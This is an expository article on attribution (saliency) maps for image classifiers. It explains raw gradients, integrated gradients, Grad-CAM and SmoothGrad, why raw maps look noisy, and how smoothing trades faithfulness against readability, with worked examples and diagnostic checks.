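# Smoothing and regularising attribution maps, and what it costs in faithfulness

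## What attribution maps show and what it means for one to be faithful

An attribution map gives each element of an input a score meant to show how much that element mattered to one output of a model. For an image classifier, which assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, the elements are usually pixels, and the scores appear as a heat map over the picture. Many papers call an attribution map a saliency map.

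Developers use attribution maps to find out what a model relies on. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and its maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added pictures of male nurses and female doctors, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

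A map supports a conclusion like that only if it shows what the model used. Maps computed in the most direct way tend to look like scattered noise, and researchers have found many ways to smooth them. Critics argue that smoothing makes a map easier to read by making it a less accurate description of the model.

### The class score and the raw gradient map

A classification network computes a class score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$ on input $x$, and predicts the class with the highest score. Networks usually then convert the scores into probabilities that sum to one. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the unconverted scores, since the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

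The gradient of the score is the list of its partial derivatives: for each input element, the rate at which the score changes when that element changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. The raw gradient map is this list arranged in the shape of the picture, with no further processing:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, produces the whole map in one pass. A colour picture has three derivatives per pixel, so Simonyan and colleagues kept the one with the largest absolute value.

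A linear model with three inputs can be worked by hand. If its score is $S = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.5x_3 + 1$, then the input $(1, 0, 4)$ gives $S = 3 - 0 + 2 + 1 = 6$.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Gradient | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Value × gradient | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The gradient is the list of weights, whatever the input. $x_2$ ranks second by absolute value in the gradient, but last in the bottom row, because its value was zero and it added nothing to the score of 6. Both rows are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a change in an input, and the product measures how much of the present score came from that input. "How much it mattered" could mean either, even for a model that anyone can read in full.

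A deep network is not linear, so its gradient differs from picture to picture. Near a given picture, though, the score is approximately linear, with the gradient as its weights. The raw gradient map therefore describes exactly how the score responds to very small changes, but it may carry little information about larger ones, such as removing a whole object.

### Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

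*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example where the gradient fails. The function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, so a raw gradient map would give $x$ no importance, although $x$ is the only input and moved the output from 0 to 1. The function has saturated, meaning that its output no longer responds to small changes in a feature that determined it.

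Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input. The baseline is an input chosen to represent no signal, such as a black image.

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the full change in the output. In general, the attributions sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check that the attributions add up to this difference.

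Attributions depend heavily on the choice of baseline. For the linear model above, a baseline of $(0, 0, 0)$ gives the attributions $(3, 0, 2)$. A baseline of $(1, 1, 1)$ gives $(0, 2, 1.5)$, which moves $x_2$ from last place to first. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that multiplying by pixel values in this way leaves a black ball on a white background blank in the map, even if the network correctly recognises the ball.

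Grad-CAM starts from a late layer of the network instead of from the pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, which pass a picture through successive banks of filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a small grid of activations that keeps the rough layout of the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues average the gradient of the class score over all $Z$ positions of feature map $A^k$ to get one weight per feature map, add up the feature maps with those weights, and set negative totals to zero:

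$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

For VGG-16, a widely used network, Grad-CAM produces a 14 by 14 grid of numbers. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the picture, often 224 by 224 pixels, by interpolating between its values, so each number covers a block of about 16 by 16 pixels. Much of the softness of a Grad-CAM heat map comes from this enlargement, which adds no finer detail.

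### What a raw map looks like

The raw gradient map of a photograph is usually a speckle of bright dots. In Smilkov and colleagues' example, a photograph of a gazelle, the bright pixels only roughly match the animal. A few pixels can have gradients so much larger than the rest that an uncorrected map looks almost entirely black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the scores at the 99th percentile. For photographs, they also discard the gradient's sign, because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one give gradients of opposite sign.

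Even the maps that papers present as raw usually reflect a few display choices. Simonyan and colleagues also computed each of their maps on ten cropped and reflected versions of the picture and averaged the results.

Attribution maps are still criticised as noisy, as they were in 2017. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes raw maps as noisy, and Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, give noise and instability as reasons why gradient maps are of limited use where the stakes are high. If a map has dots on both the animal and the grass, it gives a reader little help in telling which one the classifier relied on. Some early users also used maps to locate objects. Simonyan and colleagues found that a map might mark only the most distinctive part of an object, so they ran a colour segmentation to fill in the rest.

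Whether cleaning an attribution map is a good idea depends on what the dots are. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could tell in advance. The seemingly random pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case cleaning removes part of the explanation. But they conjectured that the gradient fluctuates sharply with tiny changes in the input, so averaging it over nearby inputs would be more meaningful than taking its value at a single point.

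### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which authors often confuse. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model reached its output, so an attribution map is faithful to the degree that it shows what the model used. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, regardless of what the model did.

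Attribution maps also vary in stability, which is how little they change when the input or training data changes slightly or the model is trained with a different random seed. Bhusal and colleagues distinguish input stability, for which they add noise to the picture and compare maps, from output stability, for which they compare the change in the map with the change in the model's scores.

An edge detector shows that an attribution map can be plausible and stable without being faithful. It is a classical filter that marks sharp transitions in an image, and it involves no training and no model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared its output with the attribution maps of common methods and found a striking resemblance. The edge image is plausible as an attribution map because it traces the object, and a viewer readily believes that a classifier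 would rely on the outline. It is also perfectly stable when the network is retrained with new data or a new seed, because it depends only on the input image. For the same reason, it carries no information about the network.

Some published methods produce maps that depend very little on the network's trained weights. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced those weights with random ones, layer by layer, the raw gradient map and the Grad-CAM map changed. The map from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as gradients pass back through the network, showed almost no change.

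A faithful map can also be clinically uninformative if the model relies on a confounder, as Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) point out in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a study of breast MRI scans. Someone who judged the map by its looks would then reject it, even though it exposed the model's fault. For this reason Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness altogether. They argue that people who could tell whether an explanation was right would already understand the model and would not need one. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and will be wrong for some inputs.

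Stability is more closely tied to faithfulness than plausibility is. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many tests rely on the assumption that a model which gives similar outputs for similar inputs reaches those outputs in a similar way, so a faithful explanation should barely change between the inputs. This may not hold for gradients, because two nearly identical images can have the same score but quite different gradients, and accurate maps of those gradients must then differ too.

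### Judging faithfulness without a ground truth

We could measure faithfulness directly by comparing a map with a true list of what the model used, but nobody has such a list for most trained networks. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) note that "ground truth" can mean the features that determine the correct label in the data, or the features that influence this particular model's output. Only the second bears on faithfulness. If a model identified a gazelle from the savannah around it, a hand-drawn outline of the animal would not show what the model used.

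They define the importance of a part $S_j$ by intervention, as the output with the part minus the output without it: $g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$. Removing part of a photograph, however, leaves a hole that has to be filled, and the filling may itself change the output. They therefore build artificial data whose parts can be removed without this side effect.

Another way around the problem is to build a model in which some parts of the picture are known to have no effect on the output. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) cut the connections in a VGG-style network so that the bottom 24% of the picture could not affect the output. The network still classified 66.5% of test images correctly, against 71.5% without the cut. They then made pictures with two animals of the same class, one of them in the bottom strip. Grad-CAM highlighted that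 animal too, and on average the strip held about 22% of the map's total magnitude. (They measure magnitude as a Euclidean norm, on which a perfectly even map would reach 49%.) Grad-CAM makes this error because it applies one averaged weight to a whole feature map, including positions that cannot affect the output. HiResCAM, a variant that uses a separate gradient at each position, highlighted nothing in the strip, but it also blanked 61% of the picture, including areas that did affect the output.

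Outside such constructions, the true attribution is unknown, so every judgement of faithfulness relies on a proxy. Selvaraju and colleagues wrote that a more faithful visualisation is typically less interpretable. They measured faithfulness by agreement with occlusion maps, which show how much the score changes when a patch of the image is masked. Grad-CAM had a rank correlation of 0.254 with these maps and the finer-grained guided backpropagation had 0.168, so on this measure the more readable map was also more faithful. Neither correlation is high, and masking whole patches may favour coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's.

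Poolpol and colleagues show that the result of a removal test can depend heavily on how parts of the input are removed. The test deletes parts of the input in order of their scores and records how quickly the model's confidence falls; a lower figure is better. They ran it twice with the same maps and network. When they painted the deleted patches black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347, barely better than the 0.355 for a random order. When they blocked the same patches inside the network's computation, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512.

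A stand-in for faithfulness can also determine which map scores best before any network is tested. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) consider scores that treat a map as the slopes of a linear model and check how well that model predicts the network's output on randomly altered inputs. By definition, the best map under such a score is the one that gives the best linear fit to the network's outputs on those inputs. If the alterations are vanishingly small, that map is the raw gradient. If they are larger Gaussian noise and the score uses squared error, it is the average of the gradients over that noise, which is what SmoothGrad estimates.

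Much of the dispute over smoothing depends on which measure stands in for faithfulness. One common measure is the distance between the smoothed map and the raw gradient map. By that measure, any smoothing that changes the map makes it less faithful, and no experiment could show otherwise. Either map could do better on a removal test, but the test requires feeding the model damaged pictures. Sundararajan and colleagues found that no empirical test they could think of separated a faulty attribution method from a faulty model or from the side effects of altering the data, so they turned to axioms. Others kept adding tests, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counted more than 400 metrics for evaluating explanations.

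### Four ways to tidy a map

Averaging methods compute maps for many slightly altered copies of the input and take the mean, as SmoothGrad does with random Gaussian noise. Filtering and grouping methods take a finished map and blur it, or pool its scores over small regions of similar pixels. Mask methods search for the smallest part of the picture that is enough to preserve the prediction, or whose removal destroys it, with penalties that favour smooth and compact shapes. Retraining changes the model so that its raw gradient map is cleaner. For example, Bhusal and colleagues train a network on deliberately perturbed pictures while blurring its internal feature maps.

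## Finding out where the noise comes from

A raw gradient map can look noisy for several reasons, and it is worth finding the cause before choosing a smoothing method because each calls for a different treatment. If the gradient changes sharply between nearly identical images, averaging the map over slightly altered copies of the image should help. If gradients flow back through features that have little to do with the class, the remedy is to change how backpropagation is done. If the noise depends on the random seed of the training run, averaging maps from several trained networks will suppress it, though the result no longer describes any one network. If the model really relies on scattered pixels, the map should stay as it is.

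In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) were troubled that so many attribution methods relied on explanations of the noise that nobody had rigorously tested. One explanation they list is saturation, the flattening of the score that integrated gradients corrects for. Saturation can explain why an important feature is missing from a map, but not why dots appear on an empty background.

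### Derivatives that fluctuate over tiny distances

Most convolutional classifiers contain rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. The derivative of a ReLU is therefore either 1 or 0. In a network of ReLUs and linear layers, the gradient stays constant as the picture gradually changes, then jumps when a unit switches on or off. A large network has many units, so these jumps can be very close together.

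A one-input example shows that large swings in the gradient can have little effect on the score. Suppose the score is $x$ plus a small zigzag that repeatedly rises with slope 3 for a distance of 0.005, then falls with slope −3 for the same distance. The zigzag never adds more than 0.015 to the score, but it makes the gradient alternate between 4 and −2. The average gradient over a full zigzag is 1, which is also the slope that matters for larger changes in $x$. The raw gradient correctly gives the slope within each rise or fall, but it is nearly useless for predicting the score further away.

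Smilkov and colleagues looked for this behaviour in a real classifier. They added a single random perturbation, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to a photograph and moved in a straight line from the original to the perturbed version. The two versions look the same to a person, and the model classified every image on the line correctly. Along the line, they recorded the derivatives of the class score with respect to one pixel's red, green and blue values, as a fraction of the largest derivative in the image. All three changed considerably, so the pixel could appear important in one map and unimportant in another, even though the photographs look the same.

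This is good evidence that the fluctuation exists, but it comes from one pixel of one photograph along one direction. It also doesn't show that the fluctuation is meaningless, because the derivatives of a network that responds to very fine detail could change just as sharply. Smilkov and colleagues asked for further evidence for or against their conjecture. They added that SmoothGrad might clean up maps for another reason, such as random noise affecting some textures differently from others.

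Some theory supports this. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, calculated how strongly the gradients at two different inputs are correlated in a fully connected ReLU network with random, untrained weights. The gradient is a sum over paths through the network, and a path contributes only if all its units are on. They assume that half the units in each layer are on for each input, and a quarter are on for both. The fraction of active paths common to both inputs then halves with every layer, so the correlation after $L$ layers is $1/2^L$, or about 0.001 for ten layers. The correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks, which have extra connections that skip over layers. With standard normalisation, it is still about 0.1 after 100 layers.

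It is unclear how much of this applies to a trained classifier. Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training, and two almost identical photographs would activate mostly the same units. Even so, some researchers now treat the idea as settled. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, call the irregular gradient the root cause of unstable maps and trace it to standard training, which does nothing to keep gradients regular.

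### Irrelevant activations passed back through the network

Kim and colleagues proposed a different cause. During backpropagation, a ReLU lets the gradient through wherever its input was positive, even if the feature matters little to the class. A patch of grass that activates some filters in every layer therefore usually has a nonzero gradient and shows up in the map.

Kim and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They outlined the object in 100 correctly classified pictures, then gradually blanked the network's internal activations on either the object or the background. Blanking the object reduced the correct class's lead over its nearest rival more than blanking the background did, so the background features mattered less. But the network seemed to carry background features forward about as readily as object features. They judged this last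 point by eye and left measuring it to future work.

Tracing the gradient back from the output of a larger network, Inception V4, showed that irrelevant features had fairly small gradients in the late layers. Repeated multiplication amplified these gradients on the way to the input, where they covered plain backgrounds with dots.

Rectified Gradient, or RectGrad, filters gradients at every layer to reduce noise. It multiplies each unit's activation by the gradient arriving at that unit, and blocks the gradient unless the product exceeds a threshold. In most of the experiments, only gradients at the top 2% of units in each layer passed the threshold. Applying a threshold to the finished map did not have the same effect, because the noise had already built up.

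Kim and colleagues also tested the maps' pixel rankings by keeping the top-ranked pixels of each picture, replacing the rest with a constant, and training new networks on the result. RectGrad scored 0.338 on a summary of the accuracy lost, where lower is better, compared with 0.446 for the raw gradient and 0.444 for a random ranking. The raw gradient was thus no better than chance at finding pixels from which a new network could learn the class, though the original network may have used other pixels.

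With the threshold at zero, RectGrad reduces to guided backpropagation multiplied by the input. This is worrying because guided backpropagation gives maps that hardly depend on the trained weights. Kim and colleagues argue that a higher threshold, set separately for each layer, avoids the problem. As evidence, they show that when a tiny perturbation changed the predicted class, the RectGrad map also changed, though not in every example.

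### Real reliance on scattered pixels

Kim and colleagues also tried to show that the dots need not mark pixels that matter to the network's decision. They replaced the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training picture, 10 by 10 pixels, with random values and trained a network on the altered pictures. The corner was useless for telling the classes apart, and test accuracy hardly changed, but the raw gradient maps still had nonzero scores there. They concluded that raw maps can highlight pixels that don't matter to the decision, but warned that this does not make all noise irrelevant.

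The conclusion seems too strong, because a region can be useless for the task and still affect the network's output. The nonzero gradients show that this corner did affect it. In the version of the experiment that Kim and colleagues report measurements for, every picture had the same random patch, so training didn't push the network to become insensitive to changes in that corner.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, offer a reason why a network might be sensitive to an uninformative region. They made images from two blocks stacked vertically in random order. One block held a handwritten digit that determined the class, and the other held a meaningless pattern. The gradient highlighted both blocks in ordinary networks, but only the digit in networks trained to withstand small adversarial changes.

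Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, where the map for one picture also marks places where the digit appears in other pictures. They proved that it occurs in a simplified version of the task, for a very wide network with one hidden layer. Such a map may correctly show where the score is sensitive to changes, since drawing part of a digit over the meaningless pattern could well change the score. But it misleads anyone who reads it as showing the evidence in this picture.

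Nobody has ruled out in general that the speckle in attribution maps reflects detail the network really relies on. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) question whether the speckle is noise and prove a theorem that ties it to the network's use of fine detail. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) still consider it uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model or the limits of the attribution method.

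### Randomness of training

Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order, so two runs of the same program produce different networks. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured how much this affects attribution maps. In their main experiment, they trained 30 copies of ResNet18, a small residual network, on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. The copies differed only in their random choices, and all reached between 87.4% and 89.1% validation accuracy.

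For each picture they computed the average map $\mu$ over the 30 networks and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each pixel's score. They then divided the overall size of one by the overall size of the other:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert_2}{\lVert \sigma \rVert_2}$$

A signal-to-noise ratio below 1 means the variation between networks is larger than what they have in common. For raw gradients on ResNet18 the ratio was 0.59, so the variation was about 70% larger than the shared part. Some individual maps highlighted almost none of the same areas as the average map.

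They repeated the measurement for other architectures and methods. These included LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that estimate importance by altering or leaving out parts of the input. The ratios on Imagenette were:

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
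| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

Adding SmoothGrad to integrated gradients did not make the networks agree more, except slightly on CIFAR-10. Woerl and colleagues used only 50 pictures for SmoothGrad, so small differences mean little. The result suggests that fluctuation around a picture and variation between networks are largely separate problems, and that SmoothGrad may produce clean maps that still differ from one network to the next.

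Grad-CAM is the clear exception, partly because its maps are so coarse. However, a high ratio doesn't prove that a method is faithful, because an edge detector would have an infinite ratio.

Woerl and colleagues also studied what makes the networks differ. When all the networks started from the same weights, the ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.83, so the random order of the data contributes too. In small networks trained on pictures of clothing, extra depth lowered the ratio, extra width raised it, and adding ReLUs or max-pooling lowered it sharply. Replacing the ReLUs in VGG19 with a smooth alternative made no qualitative difference, so the ReLU's sharp corner does not cause this kind of noise.

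Averaging over networks is an effective way to reduce the noise. The signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of networks, so it rises about 5.5-fold with 30 networks and 7-fold with 50. For raw gradients on ResNet18, averaging over 30 networks would raise the ratio from 0.59 to about 3.2, but would require 30 training runs.

### Why maps that disagree can all be right

Thirty networks can give 30 different maps without most of the maps being wrong. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) trained digit classifiers that differed only in their random seed. A simple statistical model correctly identified which of two networks an explanation came from about 97% of the time. Watson et al. took such inconsistency as a sign that the networks might be relying on spurious correlations, and as a reason not to trust them in healthcare.

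But networks from different training runs are different functions, so accurate maps of them should differ. Suppose two neighbouring pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$ always have the same value in the data. One training run might produce the score $2x_1$ and another the score $2x_2$. The two models give the same score on every picture in the data, yet their gradients are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, and both are correct. The average, $(1, 1)$, is not the gradient of either model. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are often nearly equal, so real networks can easily differ in this way.

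Black, Leino and Fredrikson proved a much more general version for two-class classifiers in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021). Given any such classifier, they construct another that predicts the same label for every input but has the gradients of an unrelated function, except close to the decision boundary. They do this by shifting the unrelated function up or down by a constant in each region until its sign matches the required label, which leaves its gradients unchanged. Large differences also occur in practice. On a credit-risk dataset, models of similar accuracy shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features.

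Whether to average over networks therefore depends on what the map is for. Woerl and colleagues wanted to learn about the data, for example which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will respond to treatment. The peculiarities of one network are a nuisance for that purpose, and they write that the variability "does not imply that attribution results are wrong", only that they must sometimes be incomplete. Someone auditing the one network that a hospital uses needs to see its peculiarities, and an average over 29 other networks would hide them. If the hospital instead averages the scores of all 30 networks, the averaged raw map is exact again, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients.

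### Three checks to run

One test is to add random noise to the input, too faint to see, confirm that the class score has barely moved, and compute the raw map again, repeating this several times. Comparing the rank correlation between these maps with that between maps of unrelated pictures shows how stable the map is. If the correlation is low, the derivatives fluctuate over tiny distances, and averaging over noisy copies is a reasonable treatment. If it is high, the dots are a stable feature of the network around this picture, and averaging at that noise level will not remove them.

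It also helps to see where the map is unstable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes VarGrad, which highlights the features whose gradient changes most between noisy copies of the input. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), which deals with weather forecasting, finds that noise in the input of a convolutional network shifts parts of the map sideways. A pattern may move but stay intact, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison then exaggerates the change, so it is worth comparing blurred versions too.

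One test is to retrain the network with another seed, keeping the data, architecture and settings the same, and compare maps for pictures that both networks classify correctly. If the dots move, they are specific to the individual network and reveal little about the data, though that network may still depend on them. If they stay put, they come from something the networks share, such as the architecture or the training data.

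Here too, the comparison should include larger regions. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks image regions by their attribution and correlates the rankings of different models. These correlations stayed stable across seeds, even though attribution maps can vary. Two networks' maps may therefore both highlight the animal but differ in the attribution they give its individual pixels.

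A Fourier transform splits a map into waves, from broad gradations to pixel-sized speckle. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) averages the strength of the waves over all directions and over 1,000 pictures, then fits a straight line to strength against frequency. A steep downward slope means little fine speckle, and a slope near zero means a lot. The slope hides regular patterns, but the full two-dimensional spectrum can reveal them. Isolated peaks in the spectrum, or a visible checkerboard in the map, point to the pooling and strided layers that shrink the picture inside the network. In *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), a single strided layer produces such a pattern even for a uniform image.

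An untrained network with the same architecture is a good control. Muzellec and colleagues found that fine-scale power in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step in ResNet50, and that an untrained copy showed a similar trend. Training cannot have caused the patterns that both networks share. Speckle that appears only after training is harder to interpret, because fluctuating derivatives and real reliance on fine detail can both produce it. If the speckle also persists after the nudge, real reliance is more likely, and the next step is to alter the highlighted pixels and see whether the prediction changes.

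## Averaging maps over noisy copies of the input

SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of the picture and averages the resulting maps, which reduces the effect of fluctuations in the gradient. It leaves the network unchanged and works with any method that computes a map from gradients. Most later averaging methods are variations on it.

### The procedure and its usual settings

To make a SmoothGrad map, a user takes four steps:

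1. Choose a noise level $\sigma$ and a number of copies $n$.
2. Make $n$ copies of the picture, and add to every value in each copy an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$.
3. Compute the raw gradient map of each copy, for the same class every time.
4. Average the $n$ maps element by element.

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

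Smilkov and colleagues express the noise level as a share of the input's value range, so for pixel values between 0 and 1, noise of 10% means $\sigma = 0.1$. They compared noise levels on five photographs of gazelles, using 50 noisy copies of each, and found that 10% to 20% gave a clear map that still followed the structure of the picture. They saw little change beyond 50 copies.

They made both choices by eye, because there was no accepted way to measure map quality, and noted that the best noise level varies from picture to picture. In 200 randomly chosen pictures that they also inspected, SmoothGrad's highlights stayed on the object more consistently than those of the raw gradient or integrated gradients, and it helped most when the object stood against a plain background. These visual judgements test plausibility, so the recommended settings are the ones that produce convincing maps.

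The settings have since become defaults. Bacha and George used 10% noise and 50 copies in 2025, partly to make their heat maps more visually appealing, and Myana and colleagues used the same values in 2026. The main drawback is computing time, because SmoothGrad needs one backward pass per copy. Combining 50 copies with 200-step integrated gradients takes 10,000 gradient computations for a single map.

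### The smoothed function behind the map

As the number of copies grows, the SmoothGrad map converges to the raw gradient map of a different function. Let $S_\sigma(x)$ be the average class score over all noisy versions of $x$, where $p_\sigma$ is the Gaussian density:

$$S_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[S_c(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \int S_c(x+u)\,p_\sigma(u)\,du$$

This integral is a convolution, which replaces each value of a function by a weighted average of the values around it. Differentiating under the integral sign gives

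$$\nabla S_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla S_c(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

and the right-hand side is what SmoothGrad estimates. In a ReLU network the gradient is undefined where a unit switches on or off, but a random copy lands exactly on such a point with probability zero, so the identity still holds. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, reach the same limit by treating the average as a convolution of the gradient itself.

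The map is therefore exact for the surrogate $S_\sigma$, apart from the error of using finitely many copies, just as a map averaged over several networks is exact for their averaged score. It describes the original network only to the extent that $S_\sigma$ resembles it, and theorists have used the difference between the two to argue that smoothing unavoidably reduces faithfulness.

Integrating by parts gives a second formula for the same map:

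$$\nabla S_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\, S_c(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the least-squares linear fit to the model's scores for the noisy copies, which is why SmoothGrad does best on the linear-fit metrics that Rawal and colleagues examined. A user could also estimate this slope from the scores alone when the model's gradients are unavailable.

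SmoothGrad lacks the completeness property of integrated gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that checks methods against formal properties, lists SmoothGrad among the methods whose scores need not add up to any change in the output.

### A function with a ripple

A function of one variable shows what the noise removes. Take

$$f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(100x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 10\cos(100x)$$

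The ripple repeats every 0.063 and never changes $f$ by more than 0.1, but it makes the slope vary between −9 and 11. At $x = 0$ the raw gradient is 11, although $f$ rises by only about 1 per unit over longer distances.

Averaging a cosine over Gaussian noise leaves its frequency alone and shrinks its height. Since $\mathbb{E}[\cos(100(x+\varepsilon))] = e^{-(100\sigma)^2/2}\cos(100x)$, the smoothed slope is

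$$f_\sigma'(x) = 1 + 10\,e^{-(100\sigma)^2/2}\cos(100x)$$

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Height of the ripple in the slope | Smoothed slope at $x=0$ | Standard error with 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 6.07 | 7.07 | 0.63 |
| 0.02 | 1.35 | 2.35 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.00004 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The shrinking depends strongly on frequency. At $\sigma = 0.05$, a slow wave such as $\sin(x)$ would keep 99.9% of its height. SmoothGrad therefore preserves broad changes in the score and filters out rapid ones, whether or not the model's prediction depends on them.

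### Sampling error and bias

A finite average differs from the raw gradient for two reasons. One is bias, the gap between the smoothed slope and the raw slope. In the example at $\sigma = 0.05$ and $x = 0$, the bias is $1 - 11 = -10$, and averaging more copies does not reduce it. The bias is a fidelity error, but it counts as unfaithfulness only if the user wanted to know the raw slope of 11. For a user who wants to predict what happens when $x$ changes by 0.5, the smoothed slope of 1 is a much better answer.

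The other is sampling error, which comes from using 50 random copies instead of infinitely many. The slopes at the sampled points have a standard deviation of about 7.1, so the average of 50 has a standard error of $7.1/\sqrt{50}$, or about 1, which is as large as the slope being estimated. About one run in six would give a negative slope, even though the function trends upward overall. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 5,000 samples.

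For images, too, sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites an earlier proof of this rate for SmoothGrad, with a constant that depends on the largest gradient. Averaging fifty copies therefore reduces random speckle about sevenfold, and halving the remaining speckle requires 200 copies in total.

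Taking absolute values after averaging makes the leftover error more visible. If a pixel's true smoothed gradient is zero, its estimate is equally likely to be positive or negative, but the absolute value of that estimate is about 0.8 standard errors on average, so a plain background looks faintly important everywhere.

Adding more noise may not remove the speckle that remains after smoothing. In the example, raising the noise level from 0.02 to 0.05 removes the ripple from the limit but does not reduce the error of a 50-sample average. Running SmoothGrad twice with fresh noise shows which kind of speckle is present. Dots that move between the runs are sampling error, which more copies will remove, while dots that stay are part of the smoothed function and will change only with a different noise level.

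### How the settings go wrong

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured how much attribution maps depend on settings that users usually pick by habit. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs, two ordinary networks, and versions of both networks trained to withstand small adversarial changes. With the noise fixed at 0.15, they compared SmoothGrad maps averaged over 50 copies with maps averaged over 100 to 800. The maps hardly changed for the adversarially trained networks but changed more for the ordinary ones, even where they looked stable to the eye. The maps were also highly sensitive to the noise level.

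Bansal and colleagues warn that smoothing can make two different classifiers look alike. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50's SmoothGrad map with the raw map of its adversarially trained counterpart. In one example, the maps' structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical images, was 0.52 before smoothing, 0.67 with 50 noisy copies and 0.74 with 800. On average, the similarity rose by up to 1.4 times.

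Some of that rise is harmless, because removing random speckle makes a map more similar to any map with the same broad layout. At a fixed noise level, averaging more copies doesn't change the bias and only brings the map closer to the exact average for that level. The warning applies more strongly to the noise level, which determines the function that the map describes.

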